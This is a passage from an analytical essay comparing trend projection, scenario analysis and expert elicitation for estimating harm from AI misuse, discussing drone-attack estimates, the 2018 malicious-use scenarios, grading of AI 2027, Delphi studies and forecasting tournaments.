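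Beaumont's complaint is the most serious, because outsiders can't confirm the 80 to 90% figure without evidence that only Anthropic holds. LeCun's remark concerns Anthropic's motives, but a company with something to gain may still be right. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that other critics said AI agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help. Models have since done so in simulations on AISI's ranges, which makes Anthropic's account more believable but doesn't verify it.

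The campaign is also better evidence that AI can replace hackers' labour than that it can replace their skill. The attackers were a well-resourced state group that already had capable hackers, and they used common open-source tools. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now attempt similar attacks, but this case can't show that they would succeed. The attackers stole information and no deaths were reported, so the case also doesn't show how close a less experienced group might be to causing a catastrophe. Murray draws a more limited lesson in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, arguing that even people who think little of current AI hacking would be foolish to assume it will stay that way.

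### Signs that a projection is too low

A score near the top of a test is a clear sign that a projection from it will start too low. Once a model completes the longest tasks every time, its score shows only the minimum it can do, so assessors should look for a harder test before they extend the trend. It also helps to check whether performance is still rising with the amount spent on each attempt, because an attacker who spends more may already get better results than those published.

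Another sign that a projection predicts too little harm is that its forecasts repeatedly turn out too low. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, three in a row would be too low only one time in eight. That isn't conclusive, and AISI's results aren't independent because they come from related tests. But a forecaster who only ever raises an estimate should suspect the method as well as the latest number.

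Assessors can also look outside the series they follow for a technology that is improving faster and lacks only one requirement. In the 1910s, aircraft lacked only the range to cross the Atlantic. A forecaster who followed both their speed and their range could have expected the record to jump, without knowing the exact year.

For weapons that don't exist yet, a list of the missing pieces is more useful than a trend. In 1934 Szilard's idea for a chain reaction lacked the essential piece, an element that would sustain it, and a sensible official could have set the idea aside. By early 1939 physicists had announced fission, and the remaining work was mostly engineering and funding. The same official should then have reconsidered, even though no bomb had been built and the trend in explosives hadn't changed. Raising the estimate of harm for every speculative patent would produce constant false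 alarms, so it should rise when someone supplies a missing piece or starts spending heavily to get one.

The last sign that a projection may predict too little harm is that its reassuring result depends on one obstacle, such as a shortage of skilled people. The assessor should estimate the harm without that obstacle. If the estimate rises from a few hundred deaths to a million, the projection is only as reliable as the obstacle, and evidence that the obstacle is weakening matters more than another year of data on drone prices.

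## How does projection compare with scenario analysis?

Anyone who writes a scenario about drone attacks has to decide who buys the drones, what the buyer wants and how the police react to the first explosion, while an assessor who extends a series of drone prices does not. Scenarios are therefore better at revealing factors that a price series leaves out, but worse at measuring them.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, popularized scenario analysis in the 1950s and early 1960s by describing how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, adapted it for business in the early 1970s. One of their scenarios included a steep rise in oil prices, so Shell's managers had already thought about such a shock when it came in 1973. People often cite this success, but it is one case, and exercises that didn't prepare a company for a real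 event seldom become famous.

### Running a scenario exercise

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries, including scenario analysis. Participants choose the few events or trends that matter most to the question, called driving forces, and combine them in every consistent way. They write a story about how each combination could come about and discuss the risks it would create or worsen. Then they plan responses, usually looking for ones that would help in most of these futures, since nobody knows which will occur.

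Many scenario exercises use only two driving forces because the number of combinations grows so quickly. If each force has two possible states, two forces give four futures, which fit in a small grid, and ten give 1,024. In Koessler and Schuett's example, about competition in the energy industry, the two forces are the prospects for natural gas (good or bad) and the government's role (directing the industry or leaving it alone). The analysis would include a new rival fuel only if a participant thought of it.

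Scenario analysis gives no guidance on choosing the forces, so the result depends heavily on the participants' knowledge. Koessler and Schuett also report little evidence that the futures it describes occur, and they advise against treating them as predictions. They class the method as a way to identify risks and recommend other techniques for judging likelihood. Scenarios can still serve as warnings, since planners have reason to worry if events keep matching the early part of a dangerous one.

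### A drone attack examined both ways

In Aguirre's projection, a mass attack with 200,000 commercial drones would cost 40 million dollars and kill 100,000 people. Killing a million people would require far more drones, not just more reliable ones. The calculation is the same for any attacker, whether a government or a religious cult.

An assessor could run a scenario exercise on the same attack using two driving forces from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The first is access to explosives or another dangerous payload, which an attacker needs as well as drones. The paper notes that developed countries control explosives fairly well. The second is the reach of anti-drone defences, which the paper says mostly protect places such as airports and military bases, whose owners can afford them. The next table combines these two forces into four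 invented futures.

| | Defences protect only airports and similar sites | Defences also protect crowded public places |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on explosives hold | Attackers have plenty of drones but few weapons, and carry out small attacks on crowds | Most small attacks fail, and attackers turn to other methods |
| Controls on explosives fail | A large attack kills many people and overwhelms hospitals | Defenders stop most drones at first but may run short of equipment |

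Stricter control of explosives would help most in the bottom row, and anti-drone equipment for cities would help most in the left-hand column. Better emergency care would save lives wherever an attack succeeded, so an official who didn't know which future was coming might fund that first. The grid doesn't show how many lives each measure would save. The "large attack" could kill 500 people or 50,000, so the official would need a projection to know whether it would come close to a catastrophe.

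A scenario can also follow events after the attack. In one of Brundage and colleagues' scenarios, criminals use AI to find software flaws and infect hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay a ransom of 300 euros. Defenders respond with software that attacks the infected machines, but it permanently disables millions more devices and disrupts heating and lighting. The drone calculations include defence only as a reduction in the number of drones that get through, so they cannot show a countermeasure causing harm. Multiplying the scenario's numbers is still useful. Even 90 million victims would pay only 27 billion euros in total, a tiny fraction of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 trillion dollars.

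### Why detailed stories seem likely

People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, for any two events A and B:

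P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Critics replied that some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this objection because nobody saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, probably because the invasion gave a reason for the break.

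A scenario about catastrophic misuse has the same structure, in which a motive, a purchase and a security failure each make the next step easier to imagine. A film such as "Slaughterbots" adds faces and voices, which may strengthen the effect.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for about two decades, reported a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After experts worked through several scenarios in detail, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Open-minded experts were especially prone to this, apparently because they could imagine so many ways for events to turn out.

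Suppose an official thinks a city has a 60% chance of no drone attack in the next ten years, a 30% chance of a small one and a 10% chance of a large one. After a day of scenario exercises, the official raises the chance of a small attack to 50% and of a large one to 30%, but leaves the chance of no attack at 60%. The total is now 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a large attack is then about 21%, more than double the original estimate, even though the official has no new evidence about attackers or drones.

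Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to make people consider more possibilities, not to forecast. Shell's managers didn't need an accurate probability to benefit from thinking about an oil shock in advance. If people had overlooked a danger completely, raising their estimate of it may also be an improvement. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future is valuable even if that future is unlikely.

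This defence is sound as long as readers also treat the stories that way. Brundage and colleagues warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, but they put "Forecasting" in their subtitle and mixed the stories with statements about what they expected. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that the experts forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. People use scenarios as forecasts whatever the authors intend, so it is worth checking how the scenarios turned out.

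### The 2018 scenarios in 2026

Brundage and colleagues considered only AI technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that were plausible within five years. This keeps their scenarios close to projections from present technology. The five-year limit applied to the technology and didn't mean that the attacks would happen by 2023. They expected some attacks never to happen and expected attackers to invent unforeseen ones. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI.

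Besides a few short stories, they listed 19 kinds of attack. In the next table, an attack has "happened" if there is good public evidence that someone used AI maliciously in roughly the way described. "Partly" covers attacks that only armed forces have carried out, that match only part of the description, or for which the evidence is disputed. Researchers' experiments don't count as attacks.

| Domain | Happened | Partly | No clear public case |
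|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Automated deception of victims; automated hacking; automation of criminals' routine tasks; use of data to choose victims | Discovery of new software flaws; copying a company's AI model by questioning it | Human-like bots that overwhelm a website; sabotage of consumer AI through its training data |
| Physical | None | Terrorist use of commercial drones and vehicles; AI in place of an attacker's skill; swarms; attacks far from the attacker | One person launching many autonomous drones |
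| Political | Automated state surveillance; fake video and audio of leaders | Personalised disinformation; AI-guided influence campaigns; flooding channels with noise; manipulation of what platforms show | None |

The digital scenarios matched later events best. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 fits the description of automated hacking. In August of that year, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to help extort money from at least 17 organisations. Claude wrote the ransom notes and analysed stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that attackers might eventually impersonate people in video chats. In early 2024, fraudsters used this method to deceive an employee of the engineering firm Arup, who transferred about 25 million dollars.

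The evidence on software flaws is weaker. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an online record of predictions, cites Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws by itself. That shows the capability exists, but the evidence comes from a company testing its own model, not from an attack.

The physical scenarios have come true mostly in war, and often with human pilots. Islamic State was already using commercial drones in 2018, but there is no well-known case of a terrorist delivering a bomb by driverless car. Software that guides the last part of a drone's flight has reduced the skill pilots in Ukraine need. Yet when Ukraine attacked the Russian bomber bases in 2025, its president said each of the 117 drones had its own operator. The gap between digital and physical scenarios resembles Kott and Perconti's finding that military forecasts were more accurate about information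 technology than about physical machines.

In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Neither had the effect its makers presumably wanted, since Ukraine's army kept fighting and Biden won the New Hampshire primary. An assessor who took these fakes to show that a prediction had come true would still know little about the harm they did.

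Of the 19 kinds of attack, six have happened, ten have partly happened and three have no clear public case. This is a good record for a list of dangers worth preparing for, though other scorers might score several entries differently. Some of the attacks were already under way in 2018, and broad descriptions are easy to match. Brundage and colleagues also gave no probabilities, so a scenario that never happened wouldn't count as a mistake. The timing was less useful, because most of the striking digital cases came after 2023. An agency that had expected AI-run hacking campaigns within five years would have prepared too early. The list also doesn't cover the size of attacks, and none of the cases here approached a million deaths.

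### Marking *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to prove wrong because it gives dates and figures. It follows a fictional company from 2025 until its AI greatly surpasses people in 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. A score of 1 means progress kept to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

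Overall, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. At that rate, changes that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised the estimate to about 70 to 90%.

The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue grew to about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion the scenario predicted.

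Even when predictions are clear, the overall score depends on the graders' choices. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so the graders first averaged the results within each category to give computing less weight. This produced a noticeably lower score than the 75% from averaging all 15 predictions individually. Their reasoning makes sense, and since the method lowered their score, there is no sign that they picked it to flatter themselves.

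The forecasters also had to decide which version of their prediction to check. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from their forecasting model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error, so a reader who relied on the graph would conclude that growth was a third slower than predicted.

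Their score for how much AI speeds up AI research has a different weakness, because it depends on their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. They lowered that estimate after publication, and one of them explained in a reply to a reader at Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from this revision, not from slow progress during the year. Nobody had measured the speed-up well, so a grader could have started from a different estimate and reached a different score.

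Written predictions leave even more room for judgement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concedes that some predictions were easy because they were already true at publication. A reader objects in a comment that, until something goes badly wrong, no one can grade a claim that an AI has the goals its makers intended.

The prediction closest to catastrophic misuse was that AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The authors marked it as apparently on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved models into higher risk categories. But the companies did this partly as a precaution. Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models from about the same period, found no significant benefit for beginners on its main test. The companies' decisions show that they took the risk seriously, but are weak evidence that a terrorist would get much help.

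An outside grader can correct for some of this. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which has no connection with the scenario's authors, follows 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, which was about 61% of the 44 that were testable by then. But only 14 of the 53 were confirmed, and 13 had the vague label "emerging". The tracker also uses the scenario authors' own grading as a reference point, so it isn't a fully independent check.

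The tracker found that capability advances mostly arrived later than the scenario predicted, but some security developments arrived earlier. The scenario placed the autonomous discovery of software flaws in early 2027, about a year after Anthropic reported it. Anyone who had postponed all security work because of the 65% score would have been unprepared.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 that described the next five years. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls it almost entirely right but notes that the rise in AI-generated propaganda it described did not happen. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had reason to be generous. The error about propaganda is informative because how people use AI, and how much that use affects others, depends on more than the progress of AI.

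### Stories with scores

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin tries to combine stories with estimates. The report covers existential catastrophes that result from human decisions about very powerful AI. Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 on how likely it is, assuming a particular background future, and again on how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it happened. Most scenarios also have a short illustrative story.

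His summary turns the results into words.

| Category | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War that AI causes or worsens | Moderate | High |
| Permanent global totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay, in which society becomes more fragile | High | Moderate to low |

Separating the two scores stops a scenario from seeming likely just because it is terrifying. It also helps in choosing which scenarios to examine next. Martin gives priority to those that score high on both, but keeps watch on those that score high on only one.

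Martin also tried to find out what earlier lists had missed. In a 2019 survey, researchers divided their probabilities among five AI catastrophes and an "other" option, and the median share for "other" was 20%. Martin read their descriptions of these other dangers and created new categories, such as decay, to include them. Someone extending a trend has no similar way to discover that the question was too narrow.

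The scores are much less reliable than they look. Martin says they come from intuition, not rigorous evidence, and are meant only to help set priorities. He also uses "plausibility" for what he describes in his method as likelihood, whereas Uuk and colleagues deliberately separate the two.

A ten-point scale also can't replace probabilities. In a made-up example, one scenario scores 8 for likelihood and 3 for severity, while another scores 4 and 6. Both products are 24. But if the first scenario had a 40% chance of happening and a 0.1% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, and the second had chances of 2% and 20%, the second would pose ten times the existential risk. Martin doesn't multiply his scores, but readers might do so when deciding how to divide a budget.

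The stories may also lead readers to misapply the ratings. In "60 Second War", a crisis over Taiwan sets off an arms race in biological weapons, drone swarms and new nuclear arms, and then a global war. A rating of "moderate" for war in general would be far too high for this exact sequence, but a reader who has just finished the story may associate the rating with it. Martin calls the stories speculative and uses them to show what each risk involves.

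### Choosing a method

Projection is better for questions about quantity when there is an existing device to measure. Turchin could show in 2018 that 10 billion drones would cost three times what he thought a superpower would spend, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Scenario analysis is more useful when the outcome depends on decisions, when the weapon doesn't exist yet, or when officials need to rehearse a response. It is a poor way to compare the expected harm from two dangers, because scenarios rarely include a death toll or a probability that others could check.

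A scenario can also correct a projection by revealing a factor that the calculation left out. An assessor who traces a terrorist group's steps from its first purchase will soon see that it needs explosives, which Brundage and colleagues mention but Aguirre's estimate covers only as part of the price of an armed drone. Suppose the group can afford 200,000 drones but can obtain explosives for only 2,000. At Aguirre's success rate, the expected toll falls from 100,000 deaths to 1,000. To calculate the actual effect of this limit, the assessor needs evidence about the supply of explosives.

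A factor missing from a projection can also increase the danger. In Martin's story "21st Century Visigoths", AI makes persuasion so effective that violent groups easily recruit people with technical skills. Recruits with the practical experience that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked could supply the skills a group needs, and a projection focused on AI's instructions would miss this route. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion brings such people into violent groups, so the story is a reason to look for evidence but not yet to raise the estimate.

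## How does projection compare with expert elicitation?

Some inputs to a drone calculation can't be projected because there is no past data to extend, such as the probability that a terrorist group obtains explosives for thousands of drones, or that a government orders a massacre with them. An assessor can still ask specialists to estimate these probabilities. Expert elicitation does this by a fixed procedure, so that the answer depends less on who speaks first or most confidently.

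### Delphi rounds, test questions and scored forecasts

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, giving reasons as well as numbers. The organisers summarise the answers and send them back, so someone who answered 40% can read why most others answered 5%. The experts may then revise their answers, and the organisers usually stop after two or three rounds.

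Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused by people reading a question differently. But some experts will move towards the majority just because it is the majority, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first round.

A Delphi study normally counts every expert equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives three figures, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

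Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. Cooke's calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s/p))

N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell into each of the four intervals, and p is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). χ² is a random quantity that follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to compare four counts with their expected values. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected shares at least this badly by chance. The next table gives the scores of three invented experts.

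| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

To stop experts from earning a high score with very wide ranges, Cooke multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. If Ben's information score is twice Ana's, the product is 1.00 for Ana and 0.54 for Ben, so Ana gets about 65% of the weight and Ben about 35%. Carl gets almost none, because his ranges were so narrow that half the correct answers fell outside them. The organisers then use these weights to average the experts' answers to the question they care about.

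Testing experts only helps if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. Organisers could test a drone specialist on recent prices or interception rates, but they have no past drone massacres to ask about.

Forecasting panels ask people whether events will happen soon, then score their forecasts against the outcomes. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. People with exceptional records are called superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), one way to become one is to do very well on Good Judgment Open, a public tournament on geopolitical questions. The paper's panel, LEAP, regularly asks superforecasters and AI experts for forecasts. Experts spent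 a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. They found participants through professional networks, a database of researchers and conference attendees, nominations from other participants, and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or after a nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

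Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, and 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The probabilities therefore had to add up to 100%, which prevents the error Tetlock found in scenario exercises.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
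| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Up to 10,000 dollars |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million dollars |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million dollars |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion dollars |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than 100 billion dollars |

The scale also describes eight other kinds of harm, such as the loss of privacy or democracy, and any of them can make an outcome catastrophic. The financial threshold is 100 billion dollars, a hundredth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 trillion. A cyberattack that cost 150 billion dollars and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe in this study but not under their definition or that of Maas and colleagues.

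If organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They gave 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) to weapons and cyberattacks, a category that covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They lowered that estimate to 12% if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. Neither of the survey's two other categories of malicious use, large-scale disinformation and fraud, was among the five most severe risks.

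These probabilities can't be added together because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for instance, could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the combined probability.

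The authors warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far that average might be from the truth. An average can also hide disagreement. If eight experts answered 5% and two answered 85%, the mean would be 21%, although most of them thought a catastrophe unlikely.

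The choice of participants may have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that their experts had no track record of accurate forecasting. They defend the figures as consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that margin is wide, since 2.1% and 21% are also within an order of magnitude of each other.

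### A test on energy costs

Nobody has compared elicitation and projection on catastrophic misuse, because there are no outcomes to check either method against. The best direct test concerns the cost of energy technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts that experts had made in earlier years with observed costs in 2019. It also produced the forecasts that four statistical models would have made from the data available at the time, some by extending costs over time and others by using Wright's law.

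*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports a study that compared expert and model forecasts for the six technologies that had both, looking at most ten years ahead. The models' median forecasts were closer to the observed cost for five of the six, and their 90% ranges included the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The summary comes from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre whose joint institute took part in the study.

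Six technologies is a small sample. If each method were equally likely to be more accurate for any technology, the models would be more accurate for at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The technologies also weren't independent, since the same policies and markets affected many of them. The researchers say the result doesn't show that models are better in most cases.

The finding about ranges is more convincing because other reviews support it. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier checks often found experts seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside their ranges too often. A statistical model can calculate its range from the noise in past data, as Farmer and Lafond's error formula does, while experts have to judge how uncertain to be.

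Both methods underestimated how quickly costs would fall. For five of the six technologies, their median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. Expert forecasts for batteries were particularly poor. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a price of around 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2050, which battery packs had reached by 2024. An error of about 26 years is hard to dismiss, even though the example comes from a paper that argues for learning curves and may have been chosen because it is striking.

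### What carries over to misuse

The energy result supports using trends for the parts of a misuse projection that have good historical data, such as the price of consumer drones. It gives much less support for using them to estimate the chance that an attacker will acquire a weapon or decide to use it. The models did well because they drew on years of cost data, and nobody has a comparable series for attempted mass killings.

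Experts may still be more useful if assessors ask them about something they can judge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies with little cost history. They asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised, rather than asking for a future price. They used the records of similar technologies to turn those ratings into a likely rate of learning. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs.

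An assessor could use expert elicitation for FPV drones, which have only a few years of price data. Specialists could similarly judge which stages of an attack require practical experience or tightly controlled materials. Converting those judgements into a probability of success would be much harder, because so few similar attacks are on record. The overconfidence seen in energy forecasts probably carries over, and without outcomes to check their estimates against, experts could spend decades giving ranges that are far too narrow without finding out.

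### How forecasters have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs LEAP, has tested the AI forecasts of both experts and superforecasters. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people for four months and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

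Similar mistakes appeared in later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. In late 2025 the median expert on LEAP predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

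LEAP surveyed its members between 20 April and 11 May 2026 about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The increase from 1.5 hours was already 84% of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

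Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. FRI surveyed 77 people before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial came out, and their forecasts were far too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues break the forecasts down by group in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Forecast with internet only | Forecast with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
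| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the laboratory work were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the sample included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Experts underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated how much practical help models would give in the laboratory. An assessor therefore can't correct expert forecasts by always raising them. Raising every AI forecast to offset the benchmark errors would have made the forecast for the laboratory trial even worse.

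### Biological risk and the limits of a good score

In a 2025 study, FRI also asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters directly about the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

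Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of about 1.5% a year.

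Parry and colleagues surveyed FRI's next group of forecasters after the o3 result, and the group's median forecast was still a 0.3% chance of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The two groups contained different mixes of people, and some of the second group may not have known about o3. But the result suggests that people may change their forecasts less after a discovery than they said they would.

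These numbers look very different from the Delphi study's 21%, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over 100 billion dollars lost, or comparable harm | Five years | 21% (mean) |
| FRI's 2025 study, without any assumption about AI | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year | 0.3% (median) |
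| FRI's 2025 study, if AI matches the top virologists | The same | One year | 1.5% (median) |
| Parry and colleagues, before the trial results | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage | One year | 0.3% (median) |

A yearly risk of 0.3% is about 1.5% over five years, still one-fourteenth of the Delphi figure. Most of the difference could come from cyberattacks, which FRI left out and could cost 100 billion dollars without killing anyone. Parry and colleagues also included laboratory accidents, so their forecasters would presumably put the risk from deliberate misuse alone below 0.3%.

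Selecting forecasters for their accuracy on a question with a known answer did little to settle how large the risk is. Parry and colleagues picked the 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial most accurately. This subgroup's median estimate for a large outbreak was 0.18%, close to the whole group's 0.3%. Its members still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

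Predicting a benchmark score requires understanding how fast models improve. Predicting an epidemic also requires judging who would want to cause one, whether they could make and release a pathogen, and how well governments would respond. A good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't show that a forecaster can make these other judgements well.

Outcomes can't quickly show which forecasts are more accurate either, because scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance each year and another gives it 1.5%. If nothing happens for a year, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, both close to the perfect score of zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would favour the lower estimate by only 53% to 47%.

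Scoring forecasts of many rare events together would be more informative, but it takes a great many events. If a forecaster correctly gave a 0.3% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about three should happen, but there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. No one could find 1,000 independent questions about mass killing. Questions about rare floods or bank failures could show whether a forecaster handles small probabilities sensibly, but not whether they understand terrorists.

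The wording of a question can also mislead readers of the results. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report after readers found an error in how it treated a question about what other panel members would say, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Someone may be sure that 30% of a panel will later describe progress as rapid, and still think there is only a 5% chance that they will be right.

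### When experts extend the same trend

Agreement between a projection and a panel of experts is reassuring only if the experts reached their answer in some other way, and often they have relied on the same trend. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind-energy specialists in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be 50% lower than a 2015 panel had predicted, largely because they had watched costs fall in the meantime. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* describes the new forecasts for onshore wind as "pretty consistent with long-term historical learning". The experts may have had other good reasons, but their answer gives little independent support to the learning curve.

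AI forecasts can also depend on the trends being projected. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons as the basis for its original model of when AI would take over programming work. Citing METR's trend and that forecast as separate evidence would count much of the same data twice.

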